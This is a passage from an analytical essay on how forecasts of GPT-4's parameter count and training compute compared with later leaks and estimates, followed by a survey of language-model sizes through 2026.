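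The second parameter question shows the problem most clearly. RyanBeck (2022) posted *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have?* on 29 December 2022, less than three months before the release, and it stayed open until 1 January 2025. The final forecast on Metaculus had a median of 1.75 trillion, ten times GPT-3's size, and the upper end of its middle half was only 10% above the lower end. Forecasters could have reached the median by a simple guess, but they could hardly have been this confident without new information, since calculations from chips and budgets left uncertainties of a factor of three or more. The median mostly reflects what people believed after the leaks and shouldn't count as a prediction of GPT-4's size.

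The forecast on Metaculus' *How many parameters will GPT-4 have (if it is released)?* looks very different. Its upper quartile is about six times its lower quartile. People who had read and believed the later reports would probably have given a much narrower range, so most of these forecasts were probably made before those reports. This makes 3.6 trillion parameters the best indication of what the crowd expected in advance, but the width of the range is only indirect evidence of when people forecast, and some of the 110 forecasters may have done so late.

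The crowd gave only a 2.4% probability to more than 50 trillion parameters, so it had largely dismissed the 100-trillion claim. It gave 2.3% to fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion. The median was about 20 times GPT-3's size, which is within the range of the increases between earlier GPT models, 13-fold and 117-fold. The crowd also gave a 75% probability to more than 1.4 trillion, or eight times GPT-3's size, which few people would call "not much larger". Forecasters therefore seem to have relied heavily on the trend and much less on Altman's reported remarks.

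Some forecasters may never have seen the remarks, because the notes were no longer online, and others may reasonably have distrusted a second-hand summary. They could draw on the same public information as McAleese, and combining many forecasts can cancel out individual arithmetic mistakes. But it can't reveal what OpenAI had decided or cancel a mistake that most forecasters share, such as assuming that parameters would keep growing as they had before.

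Tamay (2022) asked *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4 (if it is released)?* on 19 January 2022, and Metaculus settled the question on 23 October 2023, seven months after the release. The final median was 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 41 times GPT-3's compute and more than twice McAleese's estimate from February 2023. OpenAI's known chips suggested 10 to 100 times GPT-3's compute, so forecasters could have reached this median without leaks, but late forecasts could also have moved it.

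Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) describes a question about GPT-4's parameter count that opened on the betting site Polymarket about a month before the model's release. By late April OpenAI still hadn't given a number, so nobody could say which bets had won. Bettors have less reason to research a question if they suspect nobody will ever be able to settle it.

The crowd's median forecasts for parameters and compute also fit together badly if GPT-4 was a dense model. The forecast compute of 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would train a dense model with the forecast 3.6 trillion parameters on only about 600 billion tokens, or one token for every six parameters. Kaplan's rule gives 2.7 trillion parameters for that compute, and the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 330 billion parameters. Different people answered the two questions, possibly at different times, so the forecasts needn't agree.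 They would be compatible if GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model with trillions of parameters in total and only a few hundred billion active for each token.

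## What became known of GPT-4's size, and how the forecasts fared

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms that the model is the same general kind of network as GPT-3 and accepts images as well as text. It omits the number of parameters, hardware, training compute, training data and training method, and OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. Researchers who had built the model talked to Fortune the same week but kept its size and the number of chips secret. Almost everything people believe about GPT-4's size therefore comes from leaks and outsiders' calculations.

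### OpenAI's prediction of the loss

OpenAI did publish one result that bears on whether larger training runs stay better. It fitted the formula

L(C) = a × C^b + c

to the final losses of smaller models that it had trained in the same way. Here c plays the same part as E in the Chinchilla formula, and b is negative, so the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. The smaller models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at any partial results, and reported that the final loss matched it closely.

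OpenAI extrapolated to GPT-4 from much smaller models. If GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates, the largest of these models used about 2.1 × 10²¹, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes extracting the points from OpenAI's chart, which span about ten orders of magnitude of compute. A single A100 chip could finish the smallest training run in about 13 seconds.

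This is good evidence that the gains from scale had not faded by the time of GPT-4, but it doesn't separate the effect of size from that of data. The chart shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's own, and OpenAI did not say how it divided that compute between parameters and tokens. The same curve could belong to a model with 200 billion parameters or one with several trillion. OpenAI also measured the loss on its own program code, so the values can't be compared with the losses from the Chinchilla formula.

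OpenAI made a similar prediction for HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It averaged the logarithm of the pass rate, a smoother measure than the pass rate, and extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, because very low pass rates are hard to measure, and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published chart covers the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. The predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

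### From one trillion to 1.8 trillion

Ten days after GPT-4's release, Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023) gave the model's size as 1 trillion parameters. The figure appears in one sentence of a long story about Musk's break with OpenAI, and the reporter cited no source for it. He had spoken to eight people who knew the inside story, so one of them may have known the size, but OpenAI declined to comment. The round figure could also easily be a loose version of "more than a trillion".

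Readers debated GPT-4's size in a forum discussion, *GPT-4 Specs*. One argued that the model could have at most 343 billion parameters, because a server with eight A100 chips could hold no more than that at two bytes per parameter. The same reader later acknowledged that OpenAI might have split the model across several servers, in which case the limit would not apply.

In June, George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, gave a more detailed account on the podcast Latent Space. He said that GPT-4 had 220 billion parameters "in each head" and was an eight-way mixture model. That makes 1.76 trillion parameters in total, but Hotz objected to calling it a trillion-parameter model because he saw it as a model a little bigger than GPT-3, repeated eight times. He gave no source and claimed to know only "some rough numbers on the weights". He also said that OpenAI had trained the same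 model eight times, which is not how developers normally build a mixture-of-experts model.

Two people better placed to know seemed to agree with him, though neither worked at OpenAI. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the programming library PyTorch who worked at Meta, repeated the claim later that day. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's Bing AI, had hinted at something similar the day before. Parakhin was more likely to have first-hand knowledge because Microsoft was OpenAI's partner, but he never explicitly confirmed the claim.

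Patel and Wong (2023) published the fullest account on 10 July in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, saying they had gathered information "from many sources". The details were for paying subscribers of the newsletter SemiAnalysis, but someone soon posted them on Twitter, and The Decoder (2023) summarised them. GPT-4 reportedly had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, and sent every token through two of the experts. OpenAI reportedly trained it on about 13 trillion tokens for about $63 million and ran it on clusters of 128 GPUs.

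Patel and Wong also offered an argument that doesn't depend on their sources. GPT-4 wrote about as fast as people read, ran on A100 chips and cost 6 cents per thousand tokens. By their calculation, even eight of the newer H100 chips could not read a dense model's trillion parameters from memory fast enough to give one user 33 tokens a second. So if GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters, it probably used only some of them at a time. But a dense model with a few hundred billion parameters could also have been fast enough, so the argument supports a design that uses only some parameters at a time only if one already accepts that GPT-4 had more than a trillion.

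In March 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed a slide at the company's annual conference featuring a model called GPT-MoE with 1.8 trillion parameters. Many people took this to be GPT-4, as Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) describes. Nvidia sold chips to OpenAI and may well have known GPT-4's size. But the figure had already been public for eight months, and Nvidia could have picked it as a familiar example of a very large model. The slide therefore adds little to the earlier reports.

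### Whether the accounts are independent

Hotz's numbers and the SemiAnalysis numbers look different but nearly agree. Sixteen experts of 111 billion parameters make 1.78 trillion, and Hotz's eight blocks of 220 billion make 1.76 trillion. Each token uses two experts, which together have 222 billion parameters, almost exactly the size of one of Hotz's blocks. He also said that the model does "16 inferences", which could be a garbled memory of 16 experts. Such close agreement is unlikely to be chance. Either both accounts describe the real design, or they share a source that may have been wrong.

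Some evidence suggests that Patel had his own sources. In January 2023, five months before Hotz spoke, he wrote that GPT-4 would get past the limits of dense models, and he later said that this article had revealed OpenAI's approach at a high level. His July account also corrects Hotz on the number of experts, which he would not have done if he were simply copying him. Still, outsiders can't tell whether his "many sources" included people who had heard the story from Hotz or his circle. Several sources of varying quality support the claim that GPT-4 is a mixture of experts with more than a trillion parameters, but the figure of 13 trillion tokens comes only from SemiAnalysis.

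As of October 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed any of these figures, but researchers have mostly adopted them. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) gives GPT-4's size as 1.8 trillion parameters without qualification. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, December 2025) still had to rely on estimates of GPT-4's compute and training time.

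GPT-4's size could in principle be tested without relying on leaks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the size of closed models from their answers to obscure factual questions. A model has to store such facts because it can't work them out, so the share it gets right indicates how many parameters it has. For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicts this share better than the active count does. The 90% range is about a factor of three either way, or 0.6 to 5.4 trillion for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters. That would help rule out a dense model of GPT-3's size, but not help choose between Semafor's figure and SemiAnalysis's.

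### Checking the figures against each other

The leaked design also includes about 55 billion attention parameters that every token uses. That gives

total: 16 × 111 billion + 55 billion = 1.83 trillion,

active: 2 × 111 billion + 55 billion = 277 billion.

Rounding the active count to 280 billion, the training compute would be

6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Epoch AI used a different method, estimating 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the training hardware and the length of the run. It labels the estimate "low-precision". McAleese cited an Epoch figure of 2.2 × 10²⁵ in a review of his forecast that mentions neither Hotz nor SemiAnalysis, so Epoch probably had its estimate before the leaks. The match is therefore some evidence for the leaked numbers, though weak, because someone inventing them could have known Epoch's estimate and chosen a token count to fit it.

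Figures from the AI company Inflection allow a rough second check. Inflection said that its model Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, and it had reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its previous model. If Inflection-2.5 used at least that much, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But Inflection may have relied on the same public estimates as everyone else.

The reported cost is plausible too. An A100 running at 160 trillion operations a second would need about 38 million hours to perform 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At $1.50 an hour, the price Patel had used in January, that would cost $57 million, close to the reported $63 million. Since both the price and the total come from Patel, this shows only that his account is consistent.

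The design also makes sense as a way to spend that much compute. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the best dense model for 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP has

√(2.1 × 10²⁵ / 120) = 420 billion parameters

and trains on 8.4 trillion tokens. The reported GPT-4 has two thirds as many active parameters and about one and a half times as many tokens. Ludziejewski and colleagues found nearly the same ratio at a far smaller scale, where their best model with 32 experts had 65% as many active parameters as the best dense one. The 13 trillion tokens count repeated text more than once, so OpenAI need not have found more good text than Epoch AI thought existed.

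### The answer Metaculus could not give

Metaculus resolved its first question about GPT-4's parameter count as ambiguous, and did the same with RyanBeck's question on 17 January 2025, so the forecasts on both get no score. The most likely reason is that OpenAI never published a count, and a leak that the company hasn't confirmed is a poor basis for scoring forecasts. Anyone who accepted the leak would also have had to decide whether "how many parameters" meant 1.8 trillion or 280 billion, although most people would choose the total.

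Metaculus resolved questions about compute less consistently. It resolved Tamay's question in October 2023 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate. *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many petaFLOPs will be used* (Barnett, 2022) asked for the same quantity in different units. Its 24 forecasters gave a median of 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous. The two questions probably had different rules about which evidence counted.

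### Scoring the forecasts

The table scores the forecasts against the best available figures, which are 1.8 trillion total parameters (about 10 times GPT-3), 280 billion active parameters (1.6 times GPT-3) and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (67 times GPT-3). The two parameter figures come from an unconfirmed leak, so the first two columns of scores are reliable only if the leak is accurate. The table omits RyanBeck's question because most of its final forecast came after the leak.

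| Forecast | Against total parameters | Against active parameters | Against training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth between earlier GPT models continues: 2.2 to 20 trillion parameters | 1.2 to 11 times too high | 8 to 71 times too high | No forecast |
| Jones, July 2020: 1.75 trillion, 100 times GPT-3's compute | About right | 6 times too high | 1.5 times too high |
| Feldman, August 2021: 100 trillion | 56 times too high | 360 times too high | No forecast |
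| Altman, September 2021: not much larger than 175 billion, much more compute | Nearly 10 times too low | Roughly right | Right direction |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022: large models stay at 100 to 600 billion | 3 to 18 times too low | Within the range | No forecast |
| Kaplan's rule with 10 to 100 times GPT-3's compute: 0.94 to 5.0 trillion | Within the range | 3 to 18 times too high | Within the range |
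| 20 tokens per parameter with the same compute: 160 to 510 billion | 3.5 to 11 times too low | Within the range | Within the range |
| Metaculus, first parameter question: 3.6 trillion | 2 times too high | 13 times too high | No forecast |
| Tamay's question: 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No forecast | No forecast | 1.6 times too low |
| Barnett's question: 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No forecast | No forecast | 5 times too low |
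| McAleese, February 2023: 200 billion, 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9 times too low | 1.4 times too low | 3.7 times too low |
| Lohn, after the release: 369 to 520 billion, 1.4 to 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.5 to 4.9 times too low | 1.3 to 1.9 times too high | Within the range |

Altman's reported remark that GPT-4 would not be much larger than GPT-3 is the clearest case of a forecast whose accuracy depends on how size is measured. If he meant the parameters that each token uses, he was fairly accurate, since the leaked figure is 280 billion against GPT-3's 175 billion. If he meant all the parameters, he was wrong by nearly a factor of ten. His reported emphasis on the model's structure is consistent with a mixture of experts. His reported remark that the model would handle only text was wrong. In the forum discussion of Semafor's figure, one reader had heard that Altman promised fewer parameters than GPT-3,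 which would be wrong by either measure if the leak is right.

Forecasters who used the Chinchilla results did well on active parameters and badly on the total, while those who extended the growth of earlier models did the reverse. This is unsurprising because a compute budget limits only the active count. Most people who expected trillions of parameters had dense models in mind, so their success on the total was partly luck. A dense model with 1.8 trillion parameters would have used up GPT-4's compute after about 1.9 trillion tokens. The published Chinchilla constants give it a loss of 1.87, compared with 1.83 for a dense model with 280 billion parameters trained on 13 trillion tokens. The reported GPT-4 should have an even lower loss because of its extra experts.

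Jones came very close on both total size and compute, nearly three years ahead. But he was asking what a rich company could afford, and he later doubted that any company would soon spend so much. Compute was easier to forecast than size. The worst compute estimate in the table is off by a factor of five, and the range calculated from OpenAI's known chips, 10 to 100 times GPT-3, included the apparent figure.

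### McAleese's review of his own forecast

McAleese later compared GPT-4 with *GPT-4 Predictions*, the forecast he had published a month before the release. He found that his compute estimate was about four times too low. OpenAI had probably used at least 15,000 GPUs, the top of his range, and he inferred that training had taken four to seven months, compared with his forecast of one to six. He had expected a dense model that handled only text. He had also predicted that GPT-4 would take passages of 8,192 tokens, which was right for one version, though another could take 32,768.

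He also tried to infer GPT-4's size from its performance. He estimated a loss of 1.85 from its MMLU score, then combined that with Epoch AI's compute estimate to get 300 to 500 billion parameters. This is a sensible estimate for a dense model of the same quality, but it is above the reported active parameter count and far below the reported total. He also read GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's code as 1.2 bits per word and mistakenly converted it to 1.73 in natural logarithms, when the correct value is 0.83. Even with the correct value, a loss on code could not have tested his forecast for ordinary text.

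McAleese's review gives his MMLU forecast for GPT-4 as 79.4%, slightly above the 78.9% in the original forecast. GPT-4 scored 86.4%. He divided the 7-point gap by 86.4, got an error of 8.1%, and called the forecast fairly accurate. A reader objected that he should have compared the wrong answers. McAleese had expected GPT-4 to get 20.6% of the questions wrong, and it got 13.6% wrong, so he had predicted about 50% more mistakes than it made. The reader added that a forecast of 91% for a model that scores 99% would also be off by only 8%, yet it would predict nine times as many mistakes as the model made. McAleese replied that students with those two marks would both get an A.

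The reader's argument was stronger, at least for anyone who wants to rely on the answers. But neither measure accounts for how much GPT-4 was expected to improve. GPT-3 had scored 43.9%, and McAleese's forecast covered 84% of the rise from there to GPT-4's score. But the record just before GPT-4, held by a version of PaLM with extra training, was already 75.2%. He predicted a gain of about 4 points over that record, and GPT-4 gained 11.

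Much of the error in his forecast came from underestimating GPT-4's compute. With the leaked figures for active parameters and tokens, the Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 1.83 instead of his 1.87. At that loss, a straight line through GPT-3's score and his forecast would put GPT-4 at about 90% on MMLU. That is some 4 points too high, but closer than his original forecast, which was too low.

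## Model sizes since GPT-4

Leading models became smaller for about two years after GPT-4, and some have grown again since 2025. Erdil calculated at the end of 2024 that the leading models would by then have had close to 10 trillion parameters if growth had continued at the pace set between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

Released models show which sizes developers found worth building, but they are weak evidence about how much difference size makes. A newer model usually has better training text and methods as well as a different number of parameters, and its developer may have chosen the size for its running costs. Most leading companies also keep their models' sizes secret.

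### How the leading models shrank

The sizes of open-weight models are certain because anyone can download their parameters. At the end of 2024, the best of these models were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Both are dense, and both did better overall on benchmarks than the original GPT-4, which reportedly had 1.8 trillion total parameters and 280 billion active ones.

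For closed models, Erdil relied on price and speed. To write a token, chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, and this often limits how fast they can go. With many users at once, the chips read nearly all of a model's experts at each step. Suppose GPT-4's 1.8 trillion parameters take one byte each and sit on 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which can each read 4.8 trillion bytes a second. One step takes at least

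1.8 trillion / (16 × 4.8 trillion) = 0.023 seconds,

so each user gets at most 43 tokens a second. If 100 users share the chips and each chip costs $3 an hour, a million tokens cost about $3. A model an eighth of the size could run eight times as fast on the same chips, at an eighth of the cost per token. Real systems are slower, because chips also have to exchange data and read each user's earlier text.

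OpenAI served GPT-4o, its main model of 2024, at 100 to 150 tokens a second and charged $10 per million tokens of output. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens a second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil concluded from a more detailed version of the calculation that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or roughly 200 billion parameters. He thought this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

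Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran at about 60 tokens a second and cost $15 per million output tokens. A company with a very efficient setup might just have covered its costs at that price with a model as large as GPT-4. Erdil assumed Anthropic charged well above its costs, so he guessed a smaller size, around 400 billion parameters.

That assumption about profit is hard to check, and prices for similar models can differ widely. In July 2026 Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, also known as xAI, released Grok 4.5, which Musk called comparable to Anthropic's Opus models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives its price as $6 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. Grok 4.5 could be a quarter of the size of Opus 4.8, but SpaceXAI could also have cheaper chips or accept a smaller profit to win customers.

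### Why developers chose smaller models

Erdil gave four reasons for the shrinkage. One was the surge in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4, which made overtraining more worthwhile. Meta, for example, kept its largest model at 70 billion parameters between Llama 2 and the first release of Llama 3 but increased the training text from 2 to about 15 trillion tokens. Another was distillation, in which developers train small models to imitate larger ones. Erdil thought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably both made this way.

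Another reason was the change from Kaplan's allocation rule to Chinchilla's. This helps explain why GPT-4 used only a few hundred billion parameters per token, but it explains poorly why later models were smaller. If the leaked figures are right, GPT-4 already had about 46 training tokens per active parameter, more than twice the Chinchilla ratio.

The remaining reasons concern new ways to use computation. If a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token the user sees, it produces eleven times as much text, so the cost and speed of each token matter more. Developers had also begun to generate training text with other models, which let them spend more computation on better text without making the trained model larger.

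Erdil expected models to stop shrinking, since the change of allocation rule could happen only once and demand was unlikely to jump so sharply again. He gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation, due in early 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that the largest leading models would then grow less than tenfold over three years. He estimated that companies could already run a model with 100 trillion parameters, at a cost of about $3,000 per million tokens. He guessed that most customers would get more for their money from a model with 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasoned for longer.

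### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. According to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the model used about ten times as much computation as GPT-4 for pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text. *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the team was aiming for "another 10x jump" and had to train across several clusters of chips because no single one was large enough.

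OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, 15 times the price of GPT-4o, which suggests that GPT-4.5 was much larger. But OpenAI didn't publish the model's size, so GPT-4.5 shows the effect of more pre-training, and only indirectly the effect of more parameters.

GPT-4.5 disappointed many users. It did worse on some tests than o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost about a fiftieth as much, and within two months OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, said he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

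But a tenfold increase in compute should bring only a moderate improvement. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines accuracy as one divided by the loss and calculates that it grows as the twentieth root of compute. Ten times the compute raises accuracy by 12%, and the roughly 67-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 raises it by 23%. By 2025 users were also comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and the reasoning models, which had gained from two years of better methods.

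To separate the effect of pre-training from those methods, tmychow looked at eight Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, which Meta released within eight months. tmychow used the trend in their benchmark scores to predict how well a model with GPT-4.5's compute would do, and GPT-4.5 matched or beat the prediction. This is some evidence that pre-training was still improving models as much as expected. However, GPT-4.5 used far more compute than any Llama model, and the comparison can't fully remove the effect of differences in what OpenAI and Meta did after pre-training.

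OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025) attributes this to post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems.

Developers had typically spent about a hundredth as much on post-training as on pre-training. From late 2024, they found they could greatly improve models by training them to reason through problems step by step. Epoch AI estimates that this allowed a model to reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer spending $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million.

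OpenAI could in principle have applied the same post-training to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI decided against this because experiments on a large model take more time and computation, and competitors were pressing it to release something soon. A smaller model would also be cheaper to run. GPT-5 may not have been cheaper to develop, despite its smaller final training run, since OpenAI's total spending on research computation was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

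The savings from post-training can't continue at the same rate for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training compute after eight months, and any further increase would add substantially to total training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 in September 2026 but does not appear to have published its training compute.

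### The return of trillion-parameter models

Several later models have more than a trillion parameters in total.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | Unconfirmed leak |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | about 200 billion | Estimate from price and speed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | about 400 billion | Estimate from price and speed |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 405 billion | Published |
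| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 2025 | 671 billion | Published |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 3 trillion | Statement by Musk |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 1 trillion | Published |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | 1.05 trillion | Published |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | Published |

Open-weight models have grown again mostly in total parameters. Mistral Large 4 uses about 49 billion parameters for each token, DeepSeek-R1-0528 uses 37 billion, and Kimi K2, the 2025 predecessor of Kimi K2.5, uses about 30 billion. These figures are roughly a sixth to a ninth of GPT-4's reported 280 billion. The DeepSeek and Kimi models of 2025 were each pre-trained on about 15 trillion tokens with roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a seventh of GPT-4's estimated training compute.

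Dense models have not returned to their earlier peak size. Gwern Branwen predicted in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that PaLM would remain the largest dense language model because of the Chinchilla results. PaLM had 540 billion parameters, and the largest dense model in the table has 405 billion. He was more doubtful that mixture-of-experts models would prove useful, but they became the usual way to build very large models.

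IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports that Musk told investors Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4, and would arrive in early 2026. His company instead released Grok 4.5 in July 2026. The website Noqta reports that Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, half of Musk's figure for Grok 4, and that versions of Grok 5 with up to 10 trillion are planned.

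Erdil was therefore right that some leading models would soon be larger than GPT-4, but too few sizes are public to say whether most of the next generation were. Even a model with 10 trillion parameters would be less than six times GPT-4's reported size, which fits his forecast of slower growth.

### Newer estimates of closed models

Li's test of obscure facts gives size estimates for more recent closed models. Li measured how the share of correct answers rises with size in 93 open-weight models, then found the size that matches each closed model's score.

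| Model | Estimated total parameters | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| Grok 4 | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 0.3 to 3.4 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

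Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters for Grok 4 is inside the range. GPT-4 answered 68.6% of the questions, which corresponds to about 620 billion parameters on Li's line, a third of the leaked total. GPT-4o answered 65.4%, or about 390 billion parameters. GPT-4o is thus little more than a third smaller than GPT-4 by this method, while price and speed suggested it was an eighth of the size. Both methods are too rough to show which estimate is closer.

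Errors for individual models can be large. The test estimated Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, which have 70 billion parameters each, at about four times their true size, and Llama 4 Scout at a sixth of its true size. The test also underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer. Li thinks this is why the estimates for Anthropic's Opus models fall from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, and doesn't believe the models shrank that much.

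The estimates also depend heavily on how the answers are scored. The first version of Li's study put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the analysis and found that the code had raised negative scores to zero, which helped small models that guessed wrongly. They also found that 131 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. One asked which country Cape Simpson is in and expected "Greenland", but there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica. Correcting these problems lowered their estimate for GPT-5.5 to 1.5 trillion. They saw the change as a sign that the method was fragile and did not claim that 1.5 trillion was the true size. Li later removed many of the flawed questions and stopped subtracting points for wrong answers, which gave the estimate of 4.7 trillion in the table.

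### Sizes within one family

Models from the same family are fairer to compare, because a developer usually trains them at about the same time on similar text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 in three sizes on about 15 trillion tokens each. On MMLU, the model with 8 billion parameters scored 69%, the 70 billion model scored 84%, and the 405 billion model scored 87%. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters roughly halved the wrong answers, and going to 405 billion cut the remainder by about a quarter.

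Alibaba's 2025 Qwen3 family, pre-trained on about 36 trillion tokens, shows the same pattern. Before any post-training, MMLU scores rose at every step among the dense models, from 53% with 0.6 billion parameters to 84% with 32 billion. Li also cites a study of the older BLOOM family in which accuracy on rare facts rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size.

Training conditions can be unequal even within a model family. Meta used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the post-training of the smaller Llama 3.1 models. It made the Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters by cutting down a larger model and training the result partly on larger models' predictions. Alibaba trained the smaller Qwen3 models to imitate the larger ones during post-training. Such distillation improves the small models, so the performance gaps between the released models probably understate the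 advantage of size under equal conditions.

### Hooker's case against relying on scale

Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between scale and performance is weakening. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily beats Falcon 180B, and the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion. She also found that, over two years on a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily scores among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39% to 77%, and a growing number of larger models scored below the best small one.

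In her view, the gains came mostly from cleaner training text, training on instructions and human feedback, distillation, and letting models use tools or reason before answering. These methods add little or nothing to the cost of training. She also argued that adding parameters is an inefficient way to learn, because small models already pick up common patterns and most of the benefit of a much larger one is in rare cases. A new network design, she thought, could learn those cases with far fewer parameters. Her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* adds that scaling laws predict loss reliably but not performance on particular tasks. Lourie and colleagues support this with their finding that most tasks don't follow a simple trend.

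Hooker has a commercial interest in the answer. She co-founded Adaption Labs, which raised $50 million to build models that keep learning after initial training. Fortune (2026) calls the company a significant bet against the industry's faith in scale. The companies that sell the largest models have the opposite interest. Epoch AI has found that open models small enough for a personal computer trail the best models by less than a year, which fits her account of rapid progress in small models.

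Size can still help even when a new small model beats an old large one, as Llama 3 8B beat Falcon 180B. Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion, but Falcon is so much larger that its training still took about five times as much computation. With either the published or the refitted constants, the Chinchilla formula predicts a lower loss for Falcon, by 0.07 to 0.09. Something the formula doesn't count, such as better text or post-training, must have put Llama ahead. When Meta used much the same methods on a model with 70 billion parameters, it did better than the 8B model.

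The same reasoning applies to progress over several years. tmychow assumes that better methods make compute four times as effective every year. At that rate, after two years, a model trained with a tenth of an older model's compute would have the equivalent of 1.6 times as much and would probably perform better. A large model trained with the new methods would get the same sixteenfold benefit and outperform both.

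Li found that among open-weight models of a given size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 percentage points a month. On Li's own questions about obscure facts, scores rose by 0.13 points a month, too little to distinguish from no change. Ten times the parameters added about 16 points on those questions, so even if the monthly rise were real, a small model would need ten years of progress to match one ten times larger. Benjamin and Lawrence criticised much of Li's study, but this finding held up in every check they made.

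Two of Anthropic's models show a similar split. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on a broad index of abilities, just above Claude Fable 5 at 60, but did worse on factual knowledge. Opus 5 might be the smaller model, but Anthropic hasn't published either size.

None of this contradicts Hooker, who calls size "the most de-risked tool we have to unlock new gains" and doesn't claim that small models win under equal conditions. She argues that developers can often get more from other improvements for the same money, and the models of 2024 and 2025 largely support her argument. Small models can also get help most easily with rare facts, because they can look them up.

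AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI progress slowing down?* nevertheless calls it premature to declare the end of model scaling. tmychow expects the drawbacks of the alternatives to make larger models attractive again. Training a model to reason well in one field can weaken it in others, so a developer has to cover many fields separately. Long reasoning is also expensive to run. A model that costs a tenth as much per token but needs 20 times as many tokens to reach the same answer is twice as expensive to use.
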